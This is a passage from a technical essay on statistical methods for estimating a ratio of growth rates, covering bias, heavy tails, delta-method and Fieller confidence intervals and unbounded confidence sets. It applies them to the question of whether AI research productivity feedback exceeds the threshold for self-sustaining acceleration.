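The same thing happens if an analyst divides growth rates year by year and then averages the results. In the table above, the yearly ratios average 1.11, while dividing the average growth rates gives 0.96. The same data therefore give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. Most of the difference comes from year 2, when measured input growth was low.

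The bias formula explains the gap. A single year's input growth has a standard error of 0.50, twice that of the four-year average, so each yearly ratio has a bias of about 0.18 instead of 0.045. Averaging the four ratios does not reduce this bias, because each ratio is too high on average. With n years, the average of the ratios therefore has about n times the bias of the ratio of averages. As more years of data arrive, the standard error of the average ratio shrinks but its bias does not, so any confidence interval around it narrows around a value that is too high.

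Van Kempen, van Vliet and Duin (1995), in *Fluorescence Ratio Imaging*, demonstrated this bias in a simulation with a true ratio of 1 and a z-score of 5 for each denominator. As they increased the number of samples to 1,000, the ratio of averages converged on 1, while the average of ratios settled slightly above 1.04.

Ogliore and colleagues describe a case where this bias produced a false discovery. Iron-60 is a radioactive isotope that decays to nickel-60 and could have reached the early solar system from a nearby star such as a supernova. In 2003 Huss and a colleague reported signs of it in the Krymka meteorite, at 1.0 to 1.8 atoms per 10 million atoms of ordinary iron. For each measurement they had averaged 100 or 200 ratios, each with only 15 to 100 atoms counted in the denominator. When Ogliore and colleagues divided the total counts instead in 2011, the result was no longer distinguishable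 from zero.

Errors in measured levels are another reason to divide average growth rates instead of averaging yearly ratios. If an analyst overstates research input in one year, that year's growth comes out too high and the next year's too low. Average growth depends only on the first and last levels, so errors in between cancel, but they do not cancel in the yearly ratios. If the errors in different years' levels are independent and equally large, the average of ratios over n years of growth has n² times the bias of the ratio of averages, or 16 times with four years.

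Yearly ratios can still help detect a change in r or a departure from balanced growth. If r is constant, averaging each growth rate over the whole period and dividing once gives a better estimate.

### Why the tails are heavy

For the quotient to exceed some large number t in magnitude, estimated input growth must be smaller in magnitude than estimated software growth divided by t. If the denominator has a probability density of f(0) at zero, the chance of this is approximately

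P(|ratio| > t) ≈ 2 f(0) g_A/t

In case B this probability is about 0.23/t. The estimated ratio is beyond ±10 in about 2.4% of samples and beyond ±100 in about 0.23%. In case A the density at zero is so low that the ratio is beyond ±100 in only about one sample in a million. In both cases, increasing t tenfold reduces the probability only about tenfold, whereas the tails of a normal distribution shrink far faster.

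The ratio has no mean because its tails shrink this slowly. In case B, outcomes between 10 and 100 in magnitude contribute about 0.54 to the average magnitude, outcomes between 100 and 1,000 contribute another 0.54, and each further factor of ten adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. The variance does not exist either, because squaring gives extreme outcomes even more weight. A simulation always produces a finite mean and standard deviation, but a few extreme draws determine both, and neither converges as draws are added. This made a bootstrap standard error enormous in one fit to productivity data.

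In the extreme case, both normal variables have a mean of zero, and their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution. If they are independent and have equal standard errors, its density is 1/(π(1 + t²)). This curve is bell-shaped, but the average of a thousand draws from it is as variable as a single draw. *The Distribution of the Ratio of Jointly Normal Variables* (Cedilnik, Košmelj and Blejec, 2004) gives the general form. If the errors have correlation ρ, the centre is ρ s_A/s_I, and half of all draws fall within √(1 − ρ²) × s_A/s_I of it. If software and research input were both stagnant, the ratio of their estimated growth rates would therefore depend only on the measurement errors, not on r.

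Cedilnik and colleagues also show that when the means are not zero, the density is the Cauchy density multiplied by a second factor, which is always positive and approaches the same constant at both extremes. However much this factor reshapes the middle of the distribution, the tails still shrink at the Cauchy rate. Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, a guide for econometricians, are therefore right that no ratio of normal estimates has a finite mean or variance, although they call all such ratios Cauchy distributed, which is strictly true only when both means are zero.

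### One peak or two

Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, shows that shifting and rescaling can turn any ratio of jointly normal variables into (a + x)/(b + y), where x and y are independent standard normal variables. If the numerator and denominator have zero covariance, a and b are their respective z-scores. The original ratio has five parameters and the standard form has four, but one of the five is redundant because multiplying both variables by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. David Hinkley, who also derived the distribution, objected in 1969 that the standard form had too few parameters, and published a correction in 1970.

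The density has one peak if a is 1 or less, and always has two if a is above about 2.256. Between those values, it has one peak only if b is large enough. Both running cases have a = 3.1, so both have two peaks. The second peak comes from samples in which estimated input growth is negative, which turns a large positive ratio into a large negative one. In case B, the main peak is near 0.68 and the second, about 260 times lower, is near −2.3. In case A, the second peak is too small to matter.

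The chance of a negative denominator is about 2 in a million in case A and 2.8% in case B, assuming the standard error is known exactly. *The Distribution of the Ratio of Normal Random Variables* (Kordas and Petrakos, 2017) discusses replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which allows for a standard error estimated from few observations. Fitting a growth rate to five years of data leaves three degrees of freedom. Under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance in case A rises to about 1%. A denominator z-score of 4.6 therefore protects much less against a negative denominator when it comes from a few years of data than when it comes from a long series.

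### The bias of a ratio without a mean

If the ratio has no mean, it strictly has no bias either. The bias formula still has a finite value because it keeps only the first few terms of the expansion, which have finite means. In effect, it describes a similar distribution that leaves out the denominators closest to zero. Marsaglia makes this exclusion explicit by assuming that the denominator never falls more than four standard errors below its mean, which rules out about 3 samples in 100,000. He then gives simple formulas for the ratio's mean and variance. For case A, the mean is 1.01 by his formula, about 0.05 above the true ratio.

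Such a mean is more useful the less it changes with the cut-off. The table shows the mean ratio after discarding every sample with estimated input growth below each cut-off.

| Lowest input growth kept | Mean ratio, case A | Mean ratio, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.58 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.86 |
| Anything above zero | Infinite | Infinite |

In case A, the cut-off would have to be extremely small to affect the second decimal place of the bias, so a bias of 0.05 is meaningful. In case B, each tenfold reduction in the cut-off adds about 0.28 to the bias, which can therefore take almost any value depending on the cut-off chosen.

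The median does not have this problem. When the denominator is positive, the ratio is below the true r exactly when the estimated g_A − r g_I is negative. That difference is normal with mean zero, so it is negative half the time. Negative denominators can change the probability that the ratio is below r by no more than the fraction of samples in which they occur. The median is therefore almost exactly 0.96 in case A and about 0.92 in case B. In case A, the peak is at 0.88, the median at 0.96 and the truncated mean at 1.01, which is the usual order for a distribution with a long right tail.

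### Positive denominators and lognormal errors

Ruling out negative values of g_I and keeping the rest of the normal curve makes the ratio's mean infinite, as the last row of the table shows. The restriction seems reasonable because research input has certainly grown, but the density just above zero is still positive, so growth rates of 0.001 or 0.00001 remain possible. The ratio therefore loses its negative tail but keeps its positive one. For the mean to be finite, the denominator's density must fall towards zero as growth does, or growth must have a firm minimum. A minimum is justified only if there is evidence for it, since in case B the answer depends on where it is.

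The ratio does have a finite mean and variance if both growth rates have lognormal errors, because the ratio is then lognormal too. A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normal. Such a variable is always positive, and near zero its density shrinks faster than any power of the variable. Guillot shows that for independent errors the ratio is too high on average by a factor that works out to exactly 1 + s_I²/g_I². The approximate biases of 0.045 and 0.26 are then exact, with no truncation. Beale's estimator divides by the same factor, so it removes the bias completely if the proportional error is known.

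This convenience depends on a strong assumption about small growth rates. In case B, the normal distribution gives a 4% chance that estimated input growth is below 0.1, while a lognormal with the same mean and standard error gives about one in a million. A few years of data are not enough to tell which is right, so the choice has to rest on how the errors arise. Errors in a fitted slope add to the growth rate and do not shrink when growth is slow, which favours the normal. But the lopsided 2024 interval for software growth is much closer to symmetric on a log scale, with halves about 1.0 and 1.3 wide, which favours the lognormal.

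An analyst who chooses the lognormal must also decide whether the published growth rates are means or medians, because a lognormal's median is lower than its mean. If 1.10 and 1.15 are medians, the median ratio is 0.96 in both cases. If they are means, as in Guillot's conversion, the median ratio is 0.93 in case A and 1.03 in case B. In case B, the denominator has the larger proportional error, so its median is reduced by more than the numerator's, which moves the ratio above 1.

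## The delta-method interval, on the ratio and on its logarithm

The delta method replaces the ratio with a linear approximation at the estimate. The approximation's error is a linear combination of two normal errors, so it is normal and has a finite variance, even though the exact ratio has infinite moments. Lye and Hirschberg describe the delta method as the standard approach in econometrics, and most statistics packages include it.

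### From the expansion to a standard error

The bias calculation wrote the estimated ratio as r(1 + x − y − xy + y² + …), where x and y are the proportional errors in g_A and g_I. The delta method keeps only the first-order terms:

r̂ − r ≈ r(x − y)

The variance of x − y is the variance of x plus the variance of y minus twice their covariance. Replacing the unknown true values with estimates gives

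standard error of r̂ = r̂ √(s_A²/g_A² + s_I²/g_I² − 2s_AI/(g_A g_I))

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of r̂.

In case A, the proportional errors are 0.35/1.10 = 32% for software growth and 0.25/1.15 = 22% for input growth. Because the errors are independent, their squares add, which gives a combined proportional error of 38.5%. The standard error of the ratio is therefore 0.957 × 0.385 = 0.37, and the interval runs from 0.23 to 1.68. Software growth contributes 68% of the variance, so halving s_A would cut the standard error to 0.26, while halving s_I would cut it only to 0.32.

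Lye and Hirschberg take the multiplier from Student's t distribution instead of using 1.96. Five years of data leave three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier would be 3.18 and the wider interval would run from −0.22 to 2.13.

The covariance term can matter as much as the other two. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would narrow the case A interval to 0.43–1.48, and a correlation of −0.5 would widen it to 0.08–1.83. Hirschberg and Lye (2011) give a more extreme example in *Two Geometric Representations of Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Linear Combinations*. They estimated the unemployment rate at which Australian inflation would hold steady by dividing one regression coefficient, 1.328, by another, 0.246. The errors in the two coefficients have a correlation of about 0.97 and largely cancel in the ratio. The estimate is 5.40%, with a delta interval of 3.12% to 7.68%. Without the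 covariance term, the standard error would be 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.2.

A common shortcut treats the denominator as known and uses s_A/g_I as the standard error of the ratio. The resulting interval is 0.36 to 1.55 in both running cases, although the denominator's error is more than twice as large in case B. *When Screening Misleads* (2026) examines the shortcut in genetics, where researchers estimate the effect of a trait on a disease by dividing two regression slopes. The shortcut generally gives the wrong standard error unless the true effect is zero.

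### Three scales, three intervals

The straight line can approximate ln r instead of r, where ln r equals ln g_A − ln g_I. A small error in g_A changes ln g_A by that error divided by g_A, so the standard error of ln r̂ is the square root in the formula above, without the r̂ in front. In case A it is 0.385. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.385 on the log scale means multiplying and dividing r̂ by 2.13, which gives an interval of 0.45 to 2.04.

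The reciprocal, 1/r, is another natural choice. It is 1.05 in case A, with the same proportional error of 39%, so its interval is 0.26 to 1.84. Taking reciprocals of both ends gives an interval for r of 0.54 to 3.91.

| Scale of the straight line | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.23 to 1.68 | −0.19 to 2.10 |
| ln r | 0.45 to 2.04 | 0.29 to 3.17 |
| 1/r | 0.54 to 3.91 | above 0.44 or below −4.84 |

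Within each column, the data, method and confidence level are the same, yet the upper limit in case A more than doubles from the top row to the bottom. On the scale of 1/r², case A has no upper limit. The theory behind the delta method applies to very small errors, for which any smooth curve is nearly straight, so it gives no reason to prefer one scale to another. With a proportional error of 5% instead of 39%, all three upper limits would lie between 1.05 and 1.06.

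Researchers use different scales. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and report β, which is then 1/r. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, starts from returns of 1.25 and λ = 0.4, and derives a diminishing-returns parameter of 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. It then allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in that parameter, which is a range on the logarithmic scale. A symmetric error bar on any of these quantities becomes asymmetric when converted to another.

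### What goes wrong in case B

In case B, the standard error of the ratio is 0.58 and the interval is −0.19 to 2.10. The negative values are implausible, but the upper limit is more misleading. Input growth of 0.22 a year lies well inside the 95% interval for g_I, and with g_A at 1.10, r would be 5. Both the delta interval and its log version therefore exclude a value of r that is compatible with the data.

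This happens because the delta method approximates the ratio with a straight line. At the estimate, the ratio falls by 0.83 for each unit increase in g_I, and the method applies that slope everywhere. At the lower end of the interval for g_I, just below zero, the line gives a ratio of 1.93, but the true ratio goes to infinity as g_I falls to zero. Whenever the estimate of g_I is nonzero and the standard error is finite, the delta method gives a finite, symmetric interval for r, even if the data cannot distinguish g_I from zero. Fieller's method, which does not use a straight line, gives 0.34 to 1.99 in case A but no upper limit in case B.

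The problem does appear on the reciprocal scale, where the case B interval for 1/r runs from −0.21 to 2.30. Because this interval contains zero, it sets no upper limit on r either.

### Why the misses fall on one side

A 95% interval should lie entirely below the true value in 2.5% of samples and entirely above it in another 2.5%. The delta-method interval on the ratio is far from this balance, because its standard error depends on the same estimates as its centre.

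Suppose that case A's growth rates are the true values and that software growth is measured correctly. If an analyst underestimates input growth at 0.90, the estimated ratio is 1.22, with a standard error of 0.52 and an interval of 0.21 to 2.23. If the analyst overestimates input growth at 1.40, the estimated ratio is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.29 and an interval of 0.22 to 1.35. The lower limits are nearly equal, but the upper limits differ by almost 0.9. Because the interval is wider when the estimate is higher, it still includes the true ratio when the estimate is too high but may miss it when the estimate is too low.

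In case A, the interval lies entirely below the true r in about 4.5% of all samples and entirely above it in about 0.02%. In case B, it lies entirely below in nearly 10% of samples and almost never above. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found the same imbalance in simulations in *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means*. They cite a well-known textbook's description of the forced symmetry as the "most serious error" in such an interval.

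To first order, the covariance between r̂ and its estimated variance V is

4V(r s_I² − s_AI)/g_I²

This is positive when the two growth-rate errors are uncorrelated and zero when s_AI = r s_I², which is also the condition for the ratio to be unbiased. If the covariance s_AI is larger than that, the interval misses more often on the opposite side. The covariance is larger in the Australian example, so Fieller's interval extends much further down than the delta interval, to −10.11%, but its upper limit is only 6.91%.

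*One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) reports a result more favorable to the delta interval. It studies instrumental variables, a method that estimates a causal effect by dividing two regression coefficients. The result depends on the correlation between the error in the denominator and the error in (numerator − r × denominator). If the magnitude of this correlation is below 0.565, the interval misses the true ratio no more than 5% of the time, however imprecise the denominator. When s_AI is zero, the square of the correlation is the denominator's share of the ratio's variance, so that share must be below about 32%. Case A just meets the condition, with a correlation of 0.564, but Case B fails it, with a correlation of 0.85.

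They reassure readers about the total number of misses. They acknowledge that most misses fall on one side, but don't think this makes the interval unreliable by the usual standard. The side matters for the feedback parameter because it tilts the interval against finding that AI research could speed itself up. If r is really 1 or slightly above, an analyst using the delta interval will wrongly conclude that it is below 1 in roughly 4.5% of samples under case A's errors, instead of 2.5%, and will hardly ever make the opposite mistake.

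Correcting the estimate for bias does not fix this. *Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* (2025) centres the interval on Tin's estimator and adds second-order terms to the variance. In case A, the corrected interval is 0.17 to 1.66. Both limits are lower than those of the original interval, which was already too low in nearly all the samples where it missed the true value. The paper reports good results, especially for skewed data, but its simulations with normal data have denominator z-scores of at least 25, where all the methods it compares perform well.

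### Where the method works well

The delta method needs only summary statistics. Guillot calls its approximations dubious but points out that many alternatives need the original data, which published studies often leave out. Ho and Whitfill's quotient, for example, comes with no yearly series to resample.

The approximation is also very good when the denominator is precise. *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* (Beyene and Moineddin, 2005) compared rates of visits to arthritis specialists in 44 parts of Ontario with the provincial average. The delta and Fieller limits agreed to three decimal places because the provincial figure in the denominator was based on so many visits. If s_I in case A were 0.10, the denominator's z-score would be 11.5, and the delta interval would be 0.34 to 1.57, compared with 0.36 to 1.61 for Fieller's.

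The log version also extends easily to products, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and the squared proportional errors of independent factors therefore add. This is useful when humans still do part of the research, since the product of r and two other responses must then exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, or 0.6 of what is needed. Suppose, for illustration, that this 0.6 is the product of r, with case A's error of 39%, and two other factors with errors of 30% each. The combined error is 57%, and the interval runs from 0.20 to 1.85, so the loop could be well above the threshold of 1 even though the central estimate is well below it.

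### When to use the logarithm

The best scale depends on which growth rate is less certain. If g_I were known exactly and g_A had a normal error, the estimated ratio would be normal and the interval on r would be exact. If only g_I were uncertain, 1/r would be normal instead. The log scale suits cases between these two. Underestimating either growth rate increases the standard error of ln r̂, but underestimating g_I raises ln r̂ while underestimating g_A lowers it, so the two effects cancel when the proportional errors are equal.

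The log version is the better default for AI software, where the proportional errors are usually large and of similar size. Its limits are never negative, and its limits for 1/r are the reciprocals of those for r. Medical statisticians have long treated ratios this way. University of South Carolina's *Delta Method for Confidence Interval*, a set of lecture notes, gives standard errors for the logarithms of relative risks and odds ratios. The formula for relative risk is the one above applied to two proportions. Guillot's lognormal interval is similar, but it replaces each squared proportional error c² with ln(1 + c²) and treats the published growth rates as means. In case A it gives 0.44 to 1.96.

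The log version assumes that both growth rates are positive. Its lower limit is always above zero, so the limit of 0.29 in case B is not evidence that r is positive. The log version also works badly when the numerator is close to zero. With Tadepalli's scale-independent rate of software progress of 0.09 a year and case A's standard errors, the log interval would run from almost 0 to about 160, while the interval on r would run from −0.52 to 0.68. Wang and colleagues likewise prefer the ordinary delta interval only when the true ratio is zero. When the denominator may be close to zero, as in case B, neither version gives a reliable upper limit.

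## Fieller's interval and its three possible shapes

The delta method divides the two estimates first and approximates the error afterwards, so it is unreliable when g_I may be close to zero. The British statistician Edgar Fieller developed a method between 1932 and 1954 that avoids the division. An analyst tests every possible value of r, rejects those inconsistent with the two estimated growth rates, and reports the rest. If both estimates have normal errors of known size, the reported set contains the true r in exactly 95% of samples, no matter how imprecise the estimate of g_I is. But the set is not always an interval, and sometimes it includes every possible value of r.

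### Testing one candidate at a time

Write ĝ_A and ĝ_I for the estimated growth rates, and take a candidate value r₀. If r₀ is the true ratio, then g_A = r₀ g_I, so the difference

D(r₀) = ĝ_A − r₀ ĝ_I

has a mean of zero. It is also normal, because it is a linear combination of two jointly normal estimates. Its variance is s_A² − 2r₀ s_AI + r₀² s_I². Dividing D(r₀) by the square root of that variance gives a z-score, z(r₀), and the analyst keeps r₀ if the z-score lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

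| Candidate r₀ | D(r₀) | z(r₀), case A | z(r₀), case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 116.10 | 4.64 | 1.93 |
| −10 | 12.60 | 4.99 | 2.10 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 2.29 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 2 | −1.20 | −1.97 | −0.96 |
| 10 | −10.40 | −4.12 | −1.73 |
| 100 | −113.90 | −4.56 | −1.90 |

In case A, the candidates 0.5 and 1 pass and 2 narrowly fails. In case B, every candidate from 0.5 upwards passes. As r₀ grows, ĝ_A and s_A have less effect on z(r₀), which approaches −ĝ_I/s_I, or minus the denominator z-score. Large candidates fail in case A because that limit is −4.6, which is outside the cut-off. In case B the limit is −1.92, which is inside the cut-off, so even arbitrarily large candidates pass.

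The true r passes in 95% of samples because its z-score has a standard normal distribution, whatever the true growth rates are. Fieller's interval therefore has 95% coverage. The true r fails for being too low in 2.5% of samples and for being too high in another 2.5%, whereas the delta interval's misses in case A are nearly all on one side.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show that the same argument works without normal errors. It only needs an exact interval for the mean of D(r₀) at each r₀. They concede that this is hard to obtain in practice, because the distribution of ĝ_A − r₀ĝ_I is rarely known for other kinds of error.

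### Solving for the limits

Testing every candidate separately is unnecessary. The condition for keeping r₀ is

(ĝ_A − r₀ ĝ_I)² ≤ z²(s_A² − 2r₀ s_AI + r₀² s_I²)

with z = 1.96. Multiplying out and collecting powers of r₀ gives a r₀² + b r₀ + c ≤ 0, where

a = ĝ_I² − z² s_I²

b = −2(ĝ_A ĝ_I − z² s_AI)

c = ĝ_A² − z² s_A²

The limits are the two roots, (−b ± √(b² − 4ac))/(2a).

In case A, a = 1.3225 − 0.2401 = 1.082, b = −2.530 and c = 1.210 − 0.471 = 0.739. The roots, 0.34 and 1.99, are the limits of the 95% interval. Both are higher than the delta interval's limits of 0.23 and 1.68. The estimate of 0.96 is much nearer the lower limit than the upper one, as expected for a ratio whose errors have a long right tail.

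The covariance appears only in b. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors narrows the interval to 0.43–1.60, and a correlation of −0.5 widens it to 0.29–2.36.

Lye and Hirschberg also recommend plotting D(r₀) against r₀ with a 95% band around it. The confidence limits are the values of r₀ where the edges of the band cross zero. If one edge flattens out without crossing zero, the graph shows that the interval has no limit on that side.

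The method is exact only if the errors are normal, but the 2024 interval for software growth is lopsided. A rough adjustment is to compute the upper limit of r with a standard error of 1.56, taken from the upper half of that interval. This raises the upper limit in case A from 1.99 to 4.15 and leaves the lower limit at 0.34. The choice of s_A therefore affects the upper limit far more than the choice between the delta method and Fieller's.

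### When the set is not an interval

In case B, a = 1.3225 − 1.3829 = −0.060. The parabola opens downwards, so the condition holds outside the roots instead of between them. The roots are 0.29 and about −42, so the 95% set is all values above 0.29 and all values below −42.

The negative part arises because the 95% interval for g_I in case B extends just below zero, to −0.03. If research input were shrinking at 0.02 a year while software grew at 1.10, for example, the ratio would be −55. An analyst who is certain that both quantities have grown can discard the negative values without losing coverage, since none of them can be the true r. The remaining values are those with r at least 0.29.

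If the errors are larger still, with s_A = 0.9 and s_I = 1.0, then a = −2.52, c = −1.90 and b² − 4ac is negative. The quadratic has no real roots and is negative everywhere, so every candidate value passes the test and the confidence set is the whole real line.

| Shape | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Denominator z-score above 1.96 | Case A: 0.34 to 1.99 |
| Two half-lines | Denominator z-score below 1.96, but b² − 4ac positive | Case B: above 0.29 or below −42 |
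| Whole line | b² − 4ac negative | s_A = 0.9, s_I = 1.0 |

The condition for an interval is the same as rejecting g_I = 0 at the 5% level, and it involves neither the numerator nor the covariance. With zero covariance, the set is the whole line when the squares of the two z-scores, ĝ_A/s_A and ĝ_I/s_I, add up to less than 1.96² = 3.84. In the third example they add up to 2.82. The set can exclude some ratios even when neither growth rate is significant on its own. If both z-scores were 1.5, for example, the sum would be 4.5 and the set would exclude some negative ratios but no others. *Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* also notes a borderline case in which a is exactly zero and the set is a single half-line, but real data will practically never produce it.

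The shape also depends on the confidence level. These are the sets for case B:

| Confidence level | Fieller set, case B |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 to 6.9 |
| 94% | 0.31 to 51 |
| 95% | above 0.29 or below −42 |
| 96% | above 0.27 or below −13 |

As the confidence level rises, the upper limit increases faster and faster, passes through infinity, and reappears on the negative side. The evidence does not change abruptly between 94% and 95%. Reporting only the 90% interval hides how close the data are to setting no upper limit, while reporting only the 95% set may suggest that the data provide no evidence about large values of r. Any data set gives an unbounded result at a high enough level, although for case A that level is above 99.999%.

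### The ellipse and the wedge

Von Luxburg and Franz give a geometric version of the method. On a graph with research growth on the horizontal axis and software growth on the vertical axis, the two estimates are the point (1.15, 1.10), and their ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse centered on the point extends 1.96 s_I to each side and 1.96 s_A above and below, and it is tilted if the errors are correlated. The Fieller set consists of the slopes of all lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse.

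In case A, the ellipse covers research growth from 0.66 to 1.64, so it lies entirely to the right of the vertical axis. The two lines from the origin that are tangent to it have slopes of 0.34 and 1.99, and the interval consists of the slopes in the wedge between them. In case B, the ellipse reaches slightly across the vertical axis. The lower tangent has a slope of 0.29, and the other is past the vertical, with a slope of −42. The wedge between them therefore contains the vertical line, whose slope is infinite. In the third example, the origin is inside the ellipse, so there are no tangents and every line through the origin crosses the ellipse.

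The ellipse contains the true pair of growth rates in only about 85% of samples. It is sized so that its projection onto any single direction is a 95% interval. The larger ellipse that contains the true pair in 95% of samples would make the interval for r too wide.

The picture also shows why the method gives consistent answers for r and 1/r. Taking the reciprocal swaps the two axes but leaves the ellipse and the wedge unchanged. In case A, the Fieller interval for 1/r runs from 0.50 to 2.92, the reciprocals of the limits for r, 1.99 and 0.34. The delta limits, by contrast, depended on the scale. In case B, the Fieller set for 1/r is a single interval from −0.02 to 3.45, so researchers who report 1/r, as Bloom and colleagues in effect do, would see nothing unusual in data that leave r without an upper limit.

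A rectangle can replace the ellipse when the covariance is unknown or the errors are far from normal. The ends of the software-growth interval are then divided by the opposite ends of the input-growth interval, which analysts often do without justification. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that this method is valid but gives a wider interval than necessary. Dividing two 95% intervals gives a set with at least 90% coverage, whatever the correlation between the errors. Dividing the published 2024 interval for software growth, 0.41 to 4.16, by case A's interval for input growth gives 0.25 to 6.3. Using two 97.5% intervals instead would guarantee at least 95% coverage.

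### Few years of data

The calculations so far treat s_A and s_I as known. If they are estimated from a short series, Student's t distribution should replace the normal one. Fitting straight lines to six yearly values of ln A and ln I leaves four degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.78. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78 in the quadratic gives an interval of 0.11 to 2.90 for case A. With three degrees of freedom, the interval is −0.01 to 3.68. With three yearly values, there is one degree of freedom, the critical value is 12.7, and the confidence set for case A is the whole real line.

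The t version is exact if both growth rates are estimated from the same years, the covariance comes from the same residuals, and the errors are normal and independent from year to year. The estimated variance of D(r₀) is then an ordinary sample variance with known degrees of freedom at every r₀.

The t version is only approximate if s_A and s_I come from separate data sets, because the estimated variance of D(r₀) is then a weighted sum of two sample variances, and the weights change with r₀. If s_A and s_I each have four degrees of freedom, the usual approximation gives the sum about four when r₀ is near zero or very large, but eight when r₀ is 1.4 and the two errors contribute equally. Using four throughout is therefore cautious. Ho and Whitfill's quotient has no correct number of degrees of freedom, because s_A comes from a published interval and s_I is illustrative. The range 0.11 to 2.90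 only shows how much wider case A's interval would be if both errors were based solely on six years of data.

### A regression for each candidate

An analyst with yearly data can get the same set without computing s_A, s_I or s_AI. For each candidate r₀:

1. Compute ln A − r₀ ln I for every year.
2. Regress this series on time.
3. Keep r₀ if the slope is not significantly different from zero.

If r₀ is the true ratio and growth is balanced, the two trends cancel and the combined series has no slope. The recipe reproduces Fieller's test because least-squares slopes are additive. The slope of the combined series is exactly ĝ_A − r₀ĝ_I, and its residual in each year is u − r₀v, where u and v are the residuals of ln A and ln I. Squaring and summing these residuals gives

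Σ(u − r₀v)² = Σu² − 2r₀ Σuv + r₀² Σv²

Dividing the three sums by (n − 2)S gives s_A², s_AI and s_I², so the squared standard error that the regression software prints equals s_A² − 2r₀ s_AI + r₀² s_I². The middle term already accounts for the covariance.

The five-year residuals given earlier, which had a correlation of 0.51, illustrate this. Suppose the fitted slopes are 1.10 and 1.15. With three degrees of freedom, the analyst keeps candidate ratios whose t-statistic is between −3.18 and 3.18.

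| r₀ | Slope of ln A − r₀ ln I | Standard error | t-statistic | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.295 | 0.060 | 4.91 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.062 | 2.91 | Yes |
| 1.1 | −0.165 | 0.071 | −2.34 | Yes |
| 1.2 | −0.280 | 0.074 | −3.76 | No |

On a finer grid, the limits are 0.79 and 1.16. Setting the covariance to zero would widen the interval to 0.72–1.26. The row for r₀ = 1 would test the explosion threshold directly, without computing the limits.

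Econometricians call this procedure the Anderson–Rubin test, after the two statisticians who proposed it around 1950 for instrumental variables. Here time is the instrument, the regression of ln I on time is the first stage, and the regression of ln A on time is the reduced form. The instrumental-variables estimate is the reduced-form slope divided by the first-stage slope. Hirschberg and Lye explain in *Inverting the indirect* that the Anderson–Rubin and Fieller intervals coincide whenever there is one instrument and one coefficient to estimate. With one instrument, the Anderson–Rubin set always contains the estimated ratio, because the slope being tested is exactly zero at that ratio. With several instruments, the set can be empty.

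The link matters because economists have studied this test much more thoroughly than ratios of growth rates. An instrument is weak when its first-stage slope is small relative to its error, and case B has the same problem. Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018), in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, examined 230 regressions from 17 papers in a leading economics journal and found that 101 had a single instrument and a single coefficient, so the estimate was a simple ratio. They recommend the Anderson–Rubin interval in such cases whether or not the instrument is strong, since using it loses nothing when the instrument is strong.

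The recipe has the weaknesses of any regression on a short time series. If one year's error carries over into the next, the reported standard error is usually too small. Hirschberg and Lye point out that standard errors designed for correlated data fix this, but those are reliable only with a long series, and AI has only a few years of comparable data. When shocks to ln A and ln I are permanent, it is better to test whether the average yearly change in ln A − r₀ ln I is zero.

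If growth is unbalanced, with software progress slowing or speeding up, ln A − r ln I has a trend even at the true r, so the test may reject the true value. Time is then no longer a valid instrument, and the Anderson–Rubin test allows for a weak instrument but not an invalid one.

### The case against unbounded sets, and the reply

Many analysts find it absurd that a 95% confidence set can contain every number, since such a set gives no information about how large r is. Von Luxburg and Franz suspect that these results are the main reason practitioners avoid Fieller's method and use makeshift alternatives.

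Any method with reliable coverage must sometimes give an unbounded set. Suppose a method's interval contains the true r in at least 95% of samples, whatever the growth rates are. If research input grows at 0.000001 a year and software at 0.001, r is 1,000. With standard errors like those in case B, data from this world look the same as data from a world in which neither quantity grows. The interval must contain 1,000 in at least 95% of samples from the first world, and therefore in essentially 95% of samples from the second. The same argument applies to a million, or to any other number. In a world without growth, the interval must therefore contain arbitrarily large numbers, and so be unbounded, at least 95% of the time.

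The argument also applies when input grows rapidly. Normal errors can take any value, so data that could arise without input growth could also arise, more rarely, when input truly grows at 1.15 a year. The method gives the same set for the same data whatever the true growth rate, so it must sometimes give an unbounded set at both growth rates. Fieller's set is unbounded in about 0.4% of samples if case A's values are the true ones, and in 52% if case B's are.

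Several statisticians proved versions of this result. *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables* (Gleser and Hwang, 1987) showed that for a class of problems that includes ratios of regression coefficients, no interval can have both positive confidence and a finite average length. *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* (Koschat, 1987) proved that no method for a ratio of normal means always gives a bounded interval with the stated coverage, and that Fieller's is the only exact method in a large class of sensible ones. *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extended the result to many economic models and showed that the delta method has zero guaranteed coverage because its interval is always bounded. Correcting the standard errors or using the bootstrap does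 not change this if the resulting interval is still always bounded.

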